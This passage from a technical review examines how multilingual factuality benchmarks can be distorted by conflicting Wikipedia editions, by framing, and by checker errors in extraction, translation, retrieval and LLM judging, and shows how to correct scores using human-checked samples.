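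Ki and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. When they put the original fact in the English article and the false version in the other language's article, the models still followed the language of the question, by 45 to 65 points. When both articles contained the same fact, the closed models' results in the two languages differed by less than one point, so the questions were not simply harder in English. The pattern also held when they added four documents from a web search.

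The preference did not clearly depend on how much text a language has online, at least in the models' final answers. For the open models, Ki and colleagues also measured the probability that a model gave to the original answer. Under conflict, this probability was 28.0 points higher for questions in Bengali than for questions in English, but only 12.6 points higher for questions in French.

A small amount of extra training cut Llama's gap from 63.0 points to 1.5 on conflicts that had shown the preference. But the training examples specified which version was correct. The researchers knew this because they had created the false version, and it would be much harder to determine with two real encyclopedias.

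Real conflicts may also be easier for a model to handle in one respect, because genuine articles often give sources and dates that help a reader decide between them. GPT-5.6-Terra, by contrast, wrote its false versions to fit smoothly into the English text.

### What this could mean for an automatic judge

The judge in a factuality benchmark is also a language model that reads passages, so it might have the same preference. This is an inference, since WALDO tested models on answering questions, not on judging claims. If so, a judge given conflicting Bengali and English passages would tend to accept the version in the claim's language. A false claim could then pass in Bengali but fail when translated into English.

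Pooling several editions would then be a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the judge would rely on the native edition whenever the editions disagreed. The effect may be weaker here, since a judge only has to assess a claim that someone else has made, and many benchmarks translate the claim into English first. Researchers could test this by giving a judge the same passages and the same claim in two languages and counting how often its verdict changes.

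### Labels for disputed claims

Most checkers cannot report a conflict between passages. Even the true, false and unknown labels that Liu and colleagues proposed do not cover a claim that one passage supports and another contradicts. A benchmark could add a label for such claims by searching for both supporting and contradicting evidence.

| | A passage contradicts the claim | No passage contradicts the claim |
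|---|---|---|
| A passage supports the claim | Disputed | Supported |
| No passage supports the claim | Contradicted | Not mentioned |

If a Bengali answer made ten claims, of which six were supported, one was disputed, one was contradicted and two were not mentioned, the benchmark could report a support score between 0.6 and 0.7. It could also report that the reference clearly contradicted only one claim in ten, which is closer to what most readers mean by a hallucination.

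Many apparent disputes would disappear on inspection. Semnani and colleagues compared two articles that converted a five-cent subway fare from 1904 into 2023 prices, one giving $2 and the other $1.70. They did not count this as a contradiction because the $2 might be rounded. In another case, the birth years 1805 and 1859 belonged to a father and son both called Jonathan Browning. Other disputes need a date, such as those about mayors, or a simple calculation, such as the one about Lúcio Costa's age. Only disputes that remain after such checks should be labeled "disputed".

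For those claims, the best answer often says who holds each view, and a benchmark should accept it. Wikipedia's editors also have to decide when to attribute a claim. Wilmot (2026), in *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, recounts an argument over the article "Gaza genocide", which described Israel's actions as genocide without attributing the view to anyone. Jimmy Wales, a co-founder of Wikipedia, proposed reporting that governments, NGOs and legal bodies had variously applied or rejected the term. The proposal angered editors who had spent a long time weighing the evidence. Attribution makes a sentence easier to verify, but deciding whether a claim needs it requires judging how settled the claim is.

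A benchmark that adopted the "disputed" label would have the same problem with unreliable references. If it applied the label mechanically, the captured Croatian edition could have led it to mark well-established history as disputed. Someone would have to examine the sources behind each version, which is slow. Even with CLAIRE's help, the outside annotators Semnani and colleagues hired spent an average of 6.5 minutes on each fact. CLAIRE alone is not accurate enough to replace them. Given one contradicted fact and one uncontradicted fact, it gave the contradicted one the higher score only about three times in four.

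Larger references would probably produce more disputed claims because they contain more passages that might conflict. An English answer could then look more controversial than the same answer in Swahili only because the Swahili edition mentions the subject just once.

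## Framing: accounts that differ though each statement is true

A reference can favour one answer over another even when every statement in it is true. One biography of a mayor might open with the hospital she built, while another opens with the fine a court gave her and never mentions the hospital. Framing, the selection, ordering and wording of facts, can leave readers of two accurate articles with very different opinions of the same person.

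Two accounts can frame a subject differently even when every statement in both is true, whereas contradictory statements cannot both be true. Framing also differs from accidental omission, where a fact is missing because no volunteer has added it yet. A single missing fact rarely shows why it is missing, so evidence of framing has to come from patterns. If an edition regularly covers politicians' awards but not their convictions, the omissions are probably not accidental.

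### A biography, a place name and a battle

In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing over a relationship with a man, and he underwent hormone injections instead of going to prison. *Multilingual Contextual Affective Analysis of LGBT People Portrayals in Wikipedia* (Park, Yan and colleagues, 2020) compares how three Wikipedia editions described this. In English he "accepted" the injections, in Spanish he "chose" them and in Russian he "preferred" them. All three verbs fit what happened, but the wording alone changes the framing, because the Spanish and Russian verbs make him look freer than he was.

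Articles can also use different names for a place without contradicting each other. The Falklands are called the Malvinas in Spanish, and a statement about their population is true under either name. The statement that Britain governs the islands and Argentina claims them is true in both languages too. But if one article gave sovereignty to Britain and the other to Argentina, they would contradict each other, not just differ in framing.

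In 1462 Vlad the Impaler, the ruler of Wallachia in what is now Romania, attacked an Ottoman camp at night. In *The Rashomon Wikipedia*, Creanga, Dinu and Dinu (2026) had a language model rate how strongly different Wikipedia editions emphasised several themes. The Turkish article scored 80 out of 100 for Vlad's cruelty and the Romanian one 60, while the Romanian article emphasised his heroism more. He could have been both brave and cruel, so these accounts are compatible, whereas conflicting casualty figures could not both be correct.

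### Which facts an edition selects

Samir and colleagues introduced InfoGap in 2024 to compare articles fact by fact. *WikiGap* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Given a French and an English article on the same subject, a language model first splits every paragraph into short factual statements, much like atomic claims. Another program turns each statement into a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar lists in any language. For each French statement, InfoGap picks the three English statements with the most similar lists. The language model then decides whether a reader could infer the French statement from any of the three. If not, InfoGap records a gap in the English article.

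That last step is close to what the judge in a factuality benchmark does. The share of French statements that pass is therefore roughly the support score the French article would get if checked against the English one. Some of the gaps may not be real, because the matching English statement might have been the fourth closest.

Samir and colleagues applied the method to about 2,700 biographies of LGBT people in English, French and Russian. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* summarises their results as showing that the editions differed greatly in the facts they included, and that the Russian edition included a disproportionate number of facts with negative connotations. The second finding is the evidence of framing, since editors who hadn't finished their articles would have no reason to omit flattering facts in particular. Local interest can also produce a one-sided selection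 without hostility. For example, Wang and colleagues note that only the Russian article on Apple's Tim Cook mentioned his association with the war between Russia and Ukraine.

Editors also select sources. Creanga and colleagues examined 119 citations in the Romanian, Hungarian and English articles on the Battle of Posada, fought between Wallachia and Hungary in 1330. Only two sources appeared in more than one edition. A language model judged that 91 per cent of the Romanian article's citations supported a pro-Romanian account, while the Hungarian article's were nearly balanced, at 23 per cent pro-Romanian and 25 per cent pro-Hungarian. An article could therefore use neutral language and still give one nation's version of events. But the lack of shared sources may have little to do with the conflict, since editors naturally cite books in their own language. Creanga and colleagues did not measure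 whether the editions share more sources on uncontested subjects.

Framing probably matters more for some subjects than others. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* converted the opening sections of articles into numbers and measured the distance between editions. It then subtracted the average distance for neutral concepts, such as chemical elements, in the same two languages. "Sacrifice" and "censorship" differed most, while "evolution" and "democracy" were among the most alike. Scientific articles were closer together than neutral ones under all three programs used to produce the numbers, but religious articles were significantly further apart under only one. The measure also can't distinguish disagreement between editions from differences in emphasis.

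### How verbs portray people

Park and colleagues studied wording on a larger scale. They took 300 common verbs in each of English, Spanish and Russian and found three typical phrases for each verb. They then asked speakers of each language to judge whether the subject had more power than the object, how active the subject was, and how the writer seemed to feel about each. In "the firefighter rescued the boy", for instance, the firefighter is powerful, active and probably admired.

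They used the answers to train a program that labels verbs in new sentences, and ran it on Wikipedia biographies of 1,340 LGBT people. Comparing the scores directly across languages would have been misleading, because Russian verbs might have more negative connotations whoever the subject is. So they matched each person with someone who was not LGBT but appeared in similar Wikipedia categories, such as American fashion businesspeople, and measured the difference between the two groups within each language.

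In English, the biographies of LGBT people scored significantly higher than the matched ones for power, activity and sentiment. In Russian, they scored significantly lower on all three. The Spanish scores were also lower, but only the difference in activity was significant. The biographies covered the same people in all three languages, so differences in their lives can't explain the pattern.

However, the program was not very accurate. Its best versions scored between 42 and 59 out of 100 at assigning one of three labels, where random guessing would score about 33. The human judges often disagreed too, usually over whether a phrase was neutral. Averages over many biographies can still reveal a pattern, but a single article's score is unreliable. Park and colleagues recommend using the program only to find articles for people to read.

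Reading the articles showed that they differed in which facts they included, as well as in wording. The Russian article on the activist Cleve Jones said that he received threats after announcing on television that he was HIV-positive, and that two men attacked him and tried to kill him. The English article mentioned his HIV status but neither the threats nor the attack, and concentrated on projects he had started, such as the AIDS Memorial Quilt. The Russian article presented him more as a victim, and the English one omitted important information.

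Differences in portrayal may also reflect what happened. Xia and Gomez-Zara (2026), in *Framing War Across Languages*, measured the same kinds of connotation in 16,058 articles from 20 editions, covering battles in 158 wars since 1900. When their own communities had fought, the Japanese, Hebrew and Russian editions portrayed their own side as more powerful and active than the enemy, while the Arabic, Ukrainian and Vietnamese editions did the reverse. Across the 20 editions, the difference in portrayed power between the two sides had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of battles that the edition's own side had won. An honest account of a defeat needs verbs such as "fail" and "retreat". Some differences between editions remained after the researchers allowed for who had won each battle.

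### How framing changes a score

Framing affects the recognition rate c by influencing which facts an edition includes. If a model writing in English correctly mentions the attack on Jones, and the benchmark checks the claim against the English article, the judge will mark it unsupported. The benchmark then reports a hallucination, even though the Russian edition contains the fact.

To see the effect on a whole answer, let u be the share of a model's true claims that are unfavourable to the subject. If the benchmark recognises a share c₁ of the favourable or neutral claims and a share c₂ of the unfavourable ones, then

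c = (1 − u)c₁ + uc₂

Suppose all of a model's claims are true and 20 per cent of them are unfavourable (u = 0.2). The reference edition supports 40 per cent of the unfavourable claims (c₂ = 0.4) and 90 per cent of the rest (c₁ = 0.9), so it supports 80 per cent overall (c = 0.80). If the model stopped mentioning anything unfavourable, c would rise to 0.90 and the reported hallucination rate would fall from 20 to 10 per cent, although the model had become less informative and no more truthful. With an edition that favours scandal, the same omission would raise the reported rate.

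Wording affects the score when an evaluative word ends up in an atomic claim. In 1940 the Soviet Union took Bessarabia from Romania after issuing an ultimatum. A program might extract the claim that the takeover was an occupation from the sentence "Soviet troops occupied Bessarabia in 1940". A judge would probably accept this claim if the reference used the word "occupation", but might reject it if the reference called the event an "accession". Replacing "occupied" with "entered" would make the claim easier to check but would also remove information, because "occupation" has a legal meaning as well as a negative tone.

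Short-answer tests can have the same problem. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* cites a finding that one model credited the invention of the radio to Alexander Popov in Russian and to Guglielmo Marconi in English and Italian. The choice depends partly on what counts as inventing it. An answer key with only one name would mark some of these replies wrong without showing the disagreement over what counts.

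The order of facts doesn't affect the support score, since the judge checks each claim separately. A biography that opens with a minor conviction and mentions a Nobel Prize only in the last line scores the same as one that does the reverse.

### One paragraph and two articles

Suppose a model writes this about an invented politician: "Marta Velin, born in 1950, was the controversial mayor of Lorna from 1990 to 1998. She opened the city's first hospital, founded its music school and won a national housing award. A court fined her for hiding a donation, and she had homes demolished to build a road."

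Two editions have articles about her, and every factual statement in both articles is true. The table shows which of the paragraph's ten claims each article supports.

| Claim | Admiring article | Critical article |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in 1950 | Yes | Yes |
| She was mayor of Lorna | Yes | Yes |
| She took office in 1990 | Yes | Yes |
| She left office in 1998 | Yes | Yes |
| She opened the first hospital | Yes | No |
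| She founded the music school | Yes | No |
| She won a housing award | Yes | No |
| A court fined her for hiding a donation | No | Yes |
| She had homes demolished for a road | No | Yes |
| She was controversial | No | Yes |

Each article supports seven of the ten claims, so the paragraph scores 70 per cent against either, and the benchmark reports a hallucination rate of 30 per cent. The scores match even though only four claims have support in both articles. If the designers excluded "controversial" as opinion, the paragraph would score 78 per cent against the admiring article and 67 per cent against the critical one.

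Some benchmarks also reward completeness, the share of the reference's claims that appear in the answer. Suppose each article contains only the seven claims marked "Yes" in its column. The next table compares the full paragraph with three shorter versions, without the optional penalty for short answers.

| Answer | Support, admiring article | Support, critical article | Completeness, admiring article | Completeness, critical article |
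|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 70% | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Shared facts and achievements | 100% | 57% | 100% | 57% |
| Shared facts and criticisms | 57% | 100% | 57% | 100% |
| Shared facts only | 100% | 100% | 57% | 57% |

If a benchmark measures only support, the safest answer gives just Velin's birth year, office and dates in office, which tells a reader nothing about how she governed. Measuring completeness as well discourages such answers, but it also rewards a model for choosing the same facts as the reference. When scored against the admiring article, the flattering answer gets full marks on both measures, even though it omits the fine and the demolitions.

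If the two articles came from different language editions, the flattering answer would have a 43-point hallucination gap between the two languages, even with a perfect translation and a perfect judge. Real articles usually have more in common than these two, so framing alone should rarely produce a gap this large.

A model's framing may also change with the language. If its Russian answers resemble the Russian edition and its English answers resemble the English one, both will score high against native references, but readers will still get different accounts. The Russian answers would score lower against a shared English reference because they include facts that the English edition leaves out.

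### Should the editions agree?

One view is that variation between editions is a defect to repair. *A Taxonomy of Knowledge Gaps for Wikimedia Projects (Second Draft)* (2020) lists the difference in content between languages as a "language gap", alongside gaps in geography and socioeconomic status. The best argument for this view is that readers shouldn't miss an important fact because of the language they speak. Creanga and colleagues found that the Russian article on Bessarabia barely mentioned Soviet deportations in the versions they checked from 2005 to 2020, while the Romanian article gave them much more attention. Calling this difference a community's perspective doesn't help a Russian reader who wants to know what happened. All editions also have a neutrality policy, and an article that presents only one nation's account doesn't meet it.

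Wang and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that knowledge is situated, meaning that people always produce it from a particular social and cultural position, so differences between editions are expected and valuable. No neutral rule can determine which of a thousand true facts belong in a short article, so anyone who merges the editions has to choose, and the result may reproduce the priorities of the largest one. Merging can also hide who contributed a fact and why it mattered to them. And if readers believe that English Wikipedia already contains everything, smaller communities lose readers and recognition, which makes it harder for them to keep their volunteers.

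The WikiGap program leaves Wikipedia's language editions separate. It runs InfoGap on English articles and displays missing facts from the French, Russian and Chinese editions in a sidebar, with links to the original sentences. In a test with 21 people, participants answered 91 per cent of quiz questions correctly with WikiGap and 73 per cent with Wikipedia's ordinary language links. The questions were based on facts that WikiGap displayed, so it was bound to have some advantage. The interviews are more informative because they showed that many participants had assumed the other editions contained the same information as the English one.

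Local perspective doesn't explain all the variation, though. Wang and colleagues ran InfoGap on articles about five dishes. The Chinese edition had 69 facts about Peking duck that the English one lacked, but it also had 62 about Wiener schnitzel and 84 about Philippine adobo. Chinese editors have no obvious local connection to schnitzel. English editors probably just never added many of these facts, and adding them wouldn't remove any community's perspective.

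The first view suggests that a benchmark should pool the editions and accept a claim if any of them supports it. The judge would then mark the claims about both the fine and the hospital as supported, whichever language the model used. The second view suggests recording which editions support each claim and not measuring completeness against any single edition. The two proposals are compatible if the benchmark only checks whether claims are true, because a pooled reference can record where each fact came from. They conflict over completeness, because measuring it requires someone to decide what every answer should include.

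Pooling also brings in mistakes. WikiGap offered English readers a claim from the French article on Peking duck that the dish became a favourite of Empress Cixi in the 18th century, but she was born in 1835. Wang and colleagues warn that deliberate disinformation could also spread this way from smaller editions to a larger audience.

A pooled reference might instead attribute contested descriptions to the people who hold them. Creanga and colleagues had a language model summarise conflicting Romanian and Turkish accounts of Vlad's night attack. When they simply asked for a summary, the results scored 0.47 out of 1 for neutrality, often because the model followed one side's version. When they told it to preserve the conflict and name the source of each claim, the score rose to 1.00. However, another language model gave these scores, and it also rated how well the summaries preserved the conflict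 and attributed claims, so the second prompt nearly described the marking scheme. Creanga and colleagues also caution that giving every account equal standing can create a false balance when one of them is plainly wrong.

### Claims that framing leaves alone

Neither view affects whether claims about dates, offices, prizes or court rulings are true, including when Velin was born and which office she held. An edition's framing can determine whether the reference contains such claims, but a benchmark can check them against any reliable source. Of the ten claims about Velin, only "controversial" depends on a judgement about how to describe her.

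Contested history is harder to classify. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) compared models' answers in several languages. The answers in all the languages agreed almost perfectly on statements about Ottoman rule and the Holocaust in Romania. But on a statement about the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Russian answers had an agreement score of only 0.15 with the overall consensus, and on a statement about the demography of Transylvania, the Hungarian answers scored 0.38. A census might seem able to settle a demographic question, so a benchmark designer could easily have classed the Transylvania statement as safe.

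## Errors made by the checking software in different languages

The checking software may fail to find a fact that the reference states correctly. In one Arabic test, a model correctly gave the price of the footballer Neymar's 2017 transfer as 222 million euros. His Arabic Wikipedia article gave the figure, but the software passed other parts of the article to the judge, which marked the claim unsupported.

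Kim and colleagues found this case while testing each part of their checker separately. Such mistakes are pipeline errors. In the formula c = a × d × r, they lower r, the share of supported claims that the checker recognises, whereas a missing fact lowers d. The checker can also accept false claims, which raises e.

### Splitting answers into claims

The first step, extraction, splits sentences into atomic claims. Kim and colleagues had three models do this for 175 to 192 sentences in each language, and native speakers counted the mistakes. The table shows the average number of mistakes per sentence.

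| Extractor | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 7B, with extra training | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

GPT-3.5 made 102 mistakes in Bengali. In 36 cases it left two facts in one claim, in 24 it lost a detail, and in 19 it produced a claim that was not in the sentence. It made no mistakes of this last kind in Spanish.

Each type of mistake affects the score differently. If the software doesn't split "born in Vicuña in 1889" into two claims, a model that gets the year wrong also gets no credit for the correct town. A duplicated claim counts twice. An invented claim is worse, because the benchmark scores the model on something it never wrote.

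The poor Bengali results were avoidable. Gemma, a small open-weight model, made slightly fewer mistakes in Bengali than in Spanish after training on 42,000 worked examples machine-translated from English. GPT-4 also did far better than GPT-3.5, so extraction is probably a smaller problem with current models.

### Translating answers into English

Translation can introduce its own errors. In the translation test by Shafayat and colleagues, scores were on average 4.0 points too low in Chinese, 2.7 too low in Bengali and 1.5 too high in Swahili. Swahili answers would therefore score about 5.5 points higher than equally accurate Chinese answers. In the main experiment, Swahili scored 13 points higher than Chinese.

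The checker was much less reliable for single biographies. Its errors had a standard deviation of 13 or 14 points in every language, including English, so only averages over many biographies are very informative.

The choice of translator also affects the scores. With GPT-3.5, the average error across the eight languages was 0.4 points. With Google Translate, scores were 3.8 points too low on average and 8.8 points too low in Chinese. Shafayat and colleagues had already decided against Google Translate because it did not keep a person's gender consistent within a text. A biography of Gabriela Mistral that switched from "she" to "he" halfway through could yield claims that no article about her supports.

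### Finding the right passage

A retriever compares each claim with the passages in an article and selects those closest in meaning. The original retriever worked only in English, so Kim and colleagues replaced it with a multilingual one. To test the new retriever, they translated English claims and articles into eight languages and checked how often the five passages it selected included the one that the original retriever had ranked first for the English version.

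The retriever being tested agreed with the English retriever 85.8 per cent of the time in English, 81.4 in Arabic, 78.3 in Hindi and only 51.8 in Bengali. The English figure is below 100 because the two retrievers sometimes select different passages, either of which may be good enough for the judge. The test measures agreement, not whether the passage settles the claim. The articles had the same content in every language, so gaps in Bengali Wikipedia can't explain the drop.

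Giving the judge more passages helped most in Bengali. When Kim and colleagues raised the number from 8 to 20, the score for GPT-4's Bengali biographies rose from 53.0 to 63.5, while the Spanish score rose from 72.8 to 77.3. The average Bengali article had only about 13 passages, so with 20 the judge could usually read all of it. Current models can read a whole article, so missed passages are one of the easiest pipeline errors to remove when the benchmark uses one article per person. A benchmark that searches an entire encyclopedia still needs a good retriever.

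Retrieval may also explain part of the benefit of translation. For Gemini's Bengali biographies, the judge agreed with human readers on 71.9 per cent of claims without translation. Translating the claims and the article before retrieval raised this to 79.5, but translating them afterwards gave only 70.3. The gain seems to have come from searching in English, not from judging in English. (For GPT-4's Bengali biographies, translating first made almost no difference to agreement, and translating afterwards reduced it by more than five points.)

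Some facts never reached the retriever because the program that converted articles to plain text left out tables, including the one that listed the tennis player Margaret Court's first major title. Kim and colleagues examined 180 claims on which Gemini and the human annotators disagreed. Missing tables accounted for 32 of them, failed retrieval for 33, and the judge's misreading of the right passage for another 33. One such passage gave the footballer Rodrygo's date of birth, but the judge still rejected a claim that stated the same date.

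### Judges that err in opposite directions

Kim and colleagues gave the same claims to four judges, each with passages from the same native Wikipedia articles. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's claims that each judge accepted, along with native speakers' verdicts.

| Judge | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali | Spanish lead over Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers, one article | 88.4 | 81.9 | 61.2 | 27.2 |
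| GPT-4 | 91.7 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.9 | 88.9 | 71.1 | 19.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 84.4 | 78.5 | 59.5 | 24.9 |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | 72.8 | 73.7 | 53.0 | 19.8 |
| Native speakers, internet | 97.3 | 90.5 | 97.5 | −0.2 |

A researcher who used Mistral would report a gap of 25 points between Spanish and Bengali, and one who used GPT-4 would report none.

GPT-4 found no gap because it often did not rely on the article. It accepted 91.7 per cent of the Bengali claims when given the article and 93.7 per cent when not. Kim and colleagues examined 60 Bengali claims on which GPT-4 and the annotators disagreed. In 40 of them, the article did not support the claim but other sources did, so GPT-4 had presumably relied on its training data.

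GPT-4's verdicts were a poor measure of whether Bengali Wikipedia supported a claim, but they were a better measure of truth than the verdicts of people restricted to one article. GPT-4 agreed with the internet labels on 90.9 per cent of claims, compared with 62.7 per cent for those people. However, GPT-4 was judging biographies it had written itself, and a model that makes an error when writing will probably accept the same error when judging. It also tended to accept too many claims when it had no article to read. In that setting it accepted 87.3 per cent of the claims in Gemini's Arabic biographies, although only about 70 per cent of all the claims in them were true.

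A judge can also produce the right average by making two kinds of mistake that cancel out. In the tests by Shafayat and colleagues, a judge that read retrieved passages scored biographies 17 points too high on average. Adding the test of a claim's wording brought the average error down to 0.4 points. Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims now roughly balanced, but this balance depends on how accurate the biographies are. From the equation for S, the score equals the true-claim rate only when

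p = e / (1 − c + e)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that rejects 10 per cent of correct answers and accepts 30 per cent of incorrect ones. It scores a model with 75 per cent accuracy correctly, but overrates worse models and underrates better ones. The biographies in the translation test had an average human score of about 59 per cent. A checker that was unbiased on those biographies could easily underrate a more accurate model, and by a different amount in each language.

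### How much of the gap came from the software

The human verdicts make it possible to separate the software's mistakes from gaps in Wikipedia. The earlier comparison of labels gave c when people read one native article. The counts that Kim and colleagues published for Gemini as a judge, with eight passages, give c for the software. Dividing the software's c by the human c gives a rough value for r, which here covers both retrieval and judging.

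| Text and language | c, people reading the article | c, software | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Gemini, Spanish | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Gemini, Arabic | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemini, Bengali | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.76 |

Whether the software did worse in Spanish or Bengali depended on which model wrote the biographies. For GPT-4's biographies, it missed a larger share of the supported claims in Spanish, so it measured a gap of 20 points where human readers found 27. A Spanish article has more supported claims for the software to miss. For Gemini's biographies, the software did slightly worse in Bengali. For both models, most of the difference in c came from what the articles contained.

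These values of r are approximate because a judge may accept true claims that the article doesn't support. With 20 passages, Gemini accepted 65 per cent of GPT-4's true Bengali claims, more than the 62 per cent for which annotators found support. Either Gemini accepted some claims using information from its training, or the annotators overlooked some evidence.

### Judges and detectors tested in 2026

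Newer studies still find large differences between languages, at least with small models. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two models 190 claims in each of four languages. The evidence for each claim was a professional fact-check, with the sentences that gave away the verdict removed. The models could answer "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

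| Language of the claims | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

Shah calls these figures accuracy, but they appear to be the share of all 190 claims that a model labelled "refuted". Llama's German figure corresponds to 134 claims, although only 109 German claims had that label in the dataset. The mix of labels also differed across the four languages, so the English and Greek rows are not directly comparable. The evidence for an effect of translation is more convincing because the claims stayed the same. Llama labelled 34 claims "refuted" in the original Romanian and 96 after translation.

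The effect on a factuality benchmark depends on which label Llama assigned instead. If the label was "not enough evidence", a benchmark with only two labels would still count the claim as unsupported, and the score would not change. If it was "supported", e would be higher in Romanian.

Detectors that need no encyclopedia may be less affected. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. One uses a model's internal activity as it begins an answer. The other two generate several answers to the same question and measure how much the answers differ, since a model that is guessing tends to give a different answer each time.

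Datta and colleagues found that the average accuracy of four models on questions about the capitals of places such as American counties was 64 per cent lower in Bengali than in English. The AUROC of the detector that reads internal activity was only 6 per cent lower. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, and guessing gives 50 per cent. They suggest that a yes-or-no decision is easier than choosing the right words in an unfamiliar language. The difference between the two declines was smaller on multiple-choice humanities questions, where accuracy fell by 36 per cent and AUROC by 22 per cent.

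The detector needed training examples in the language it was checking. A version trained only on English had an AUROC of about 80 in English but 56 in Bengali, which is not much better than guessing. Training on all five languages raised the Bengali figure to about 71.

A steady AUROC across languages also doesn't make hallucination rates comparable. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers within one language, but the same cut-off might flag 5 per cent of correct answers in English and 15 per cent in Bengali. Thoresen and Smart face the same difficulty with their classifiers. Anyone who wants to compare rates has to measure the detector's mistakes in each language.

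### Correcting a score with a human-checked sample

If a checker's error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect from the average. Rearranging S = pc + (1 − p)e gives

p = (S − e) / (c − e)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common something is, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models used as judges. People first check a sample of claims. The share of true claims in the sample that the judge accepted estimates c, and the share of false claims that it accepted estimates e.

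The published counts for GPT-4's biographies are given here as percentages of all claims. Gemini judged the claims using eight passages, and annotators with internet access decided which claims were true.

| | Spanish | Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| True and accepted | 72.1 | 52.8 |
| True and rejected | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| False and accepted | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| False and rejected | 1.9 | 2.3 |

In Bengali, S is 0.528 + 0.002 = 0.530. The judge accepted 52.8 of the 97.5 points of true claims, so c is 0.542, and 0.2 of the 2.5 points of false claims, so e is 0.08. In Spanish, S is 0.729, c is 0.741 and e is 0.296. Keeping an extra digit in c where needed,

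Bengali: p = (0.530 − 0.080) / (0.5415 − 0.080) = 0.975

Spanish: p = (0.729 − 0.296) / (0.741 − 0.296) = 0.973

The 20-point gap in the raw scores disappears. This was guaranteed here because the score and the error rates came from the same claims, so the formula only returns the share that the annotators marked true. Testing the formula requires estimating c and e on one sample and applying them to other answers.

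### Why the error rates are hard to estimate

When nearly all claims are true, a sample contains few false ones from which to estimate e, the share of false claims that the judge accepts. If the 32 Bengali biographies averaged 46 claims, as GPT-4's relevant Bengali biographies did in the larger dataset, they contained about 1,470 claims, of which roughly 37 were false. The judge accepted about 3 of those, or 8 per cent, but a sample that small is consistent with any rate from about 2 to 22 per cent.

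This uncertainty has little effect on the estimate for GPT-4 because few of its claims are false. Raising e from 0.08 to 0.22 lowers the estimate of p from 97.5 to 96.4 per cent. The effect is much larger for a less accurate model. If its raw Bengali score were 0.40, the estimate would be 69 per cent with an e of 0.08 and 56 per cent with an e of 0.22.

The size of c − e matters as well, because the formula divides by it. In both languages here it is about 0.45, so an error of 1 point in the raw score becomes an error of more than 2 points in p. If it were 0.10, the error would be 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns that the correction becomes unstable when this denominator is small. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate as

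Var(p) ≈ [ S(1 − S)/n + p²c(1 − c)/m₁ + (1 − p)²e(1 − e)/m₀ ] / (c − e)²

where n is the number of claims that only the software has judged, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true and false claims in the human-checked sample.

Suppose a researcher has people check 200 Bengali claims, and they find 195 true and 5 false. Even with unlimited software verdicts, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 7.6 points, nearly all of it from uncertainty about c. Reporting that 195 of the 200 claims were true gives a standard error of only 1.1 points. When the model is accurate and the checker is weak, the human sample alone gives a more precise estimate. Lee and colleagues work out when their method beats using human labels alone, which requires a checker with lower error rates than this one.

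They also suggest using the labels more efficiently by starting with a small pilot, such as ten correct and ten incorrect answers, to see which error rate adds more uncertainty, then concentrating further checking on that one. Finding ten false claims among GPT-4's Bengali claims would require checking about 400. Researchers could instead create false claims by altering true ones, but a judge may catch invented errors more easily than real ones.

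### Reusing error rates from another model

The correction saves the most labour if researchers can measure c and e once and reuse them for many models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing them assumes the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on every model's answers. The counts from Kim and colleagues allow a small test of this assumption. The third column below shows each model's score corrected with the error rates measured on the other model's biographies in the same language.

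| Text and language | Raw score | Corrected with the other model's error rates | Share the annotators marked true |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Spanish | 72.9 | 100.3 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4, Arabic | 73.7 | 98.4 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4, Bengali | 53.0 | 100.6 | 97.5 |
| Gemini, Spanish | 63.3 | 75.7 | 82.9 |
| Gemini, Arabic | 56.5 | 62.4 | 69.8 |
| Gemini, Bengali | 43.8 | 77.6 | 82.0 |

(The Arabic figures in the last column come from these counts and are slightly higher than those in the paper's main table.)

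Every corrected score is closer to the annotators' figure than the raw score is, and the large gap between Spanish and Bengali almost disappears for both models. But the method overrates GPT-4 by 3 to 6 points and underrates Gemini by 4 to 7, and two of the estimates exceed 100 per cent, which is impossible. The reused rates worked much better for comparing these languages than for comparing these models. They might work less well for biographies of different people, since c depends on how well the reference covers those people.

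The correction also depends on which sources the human annotators may consult. Here they could search the internet, so the correction made up for facts missing from Wikipedia as well as for the software's mistakes. If they had checked claims only against the Bengali article, the formula would have estimated how much of the text that article supports, and the coverage gap would have remained. The correction can't recover claims lost during extraction, identify which individual claims are wrong, or make up for facts that the annotators couldn't find online.

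### A corrected estimate for 30 languages

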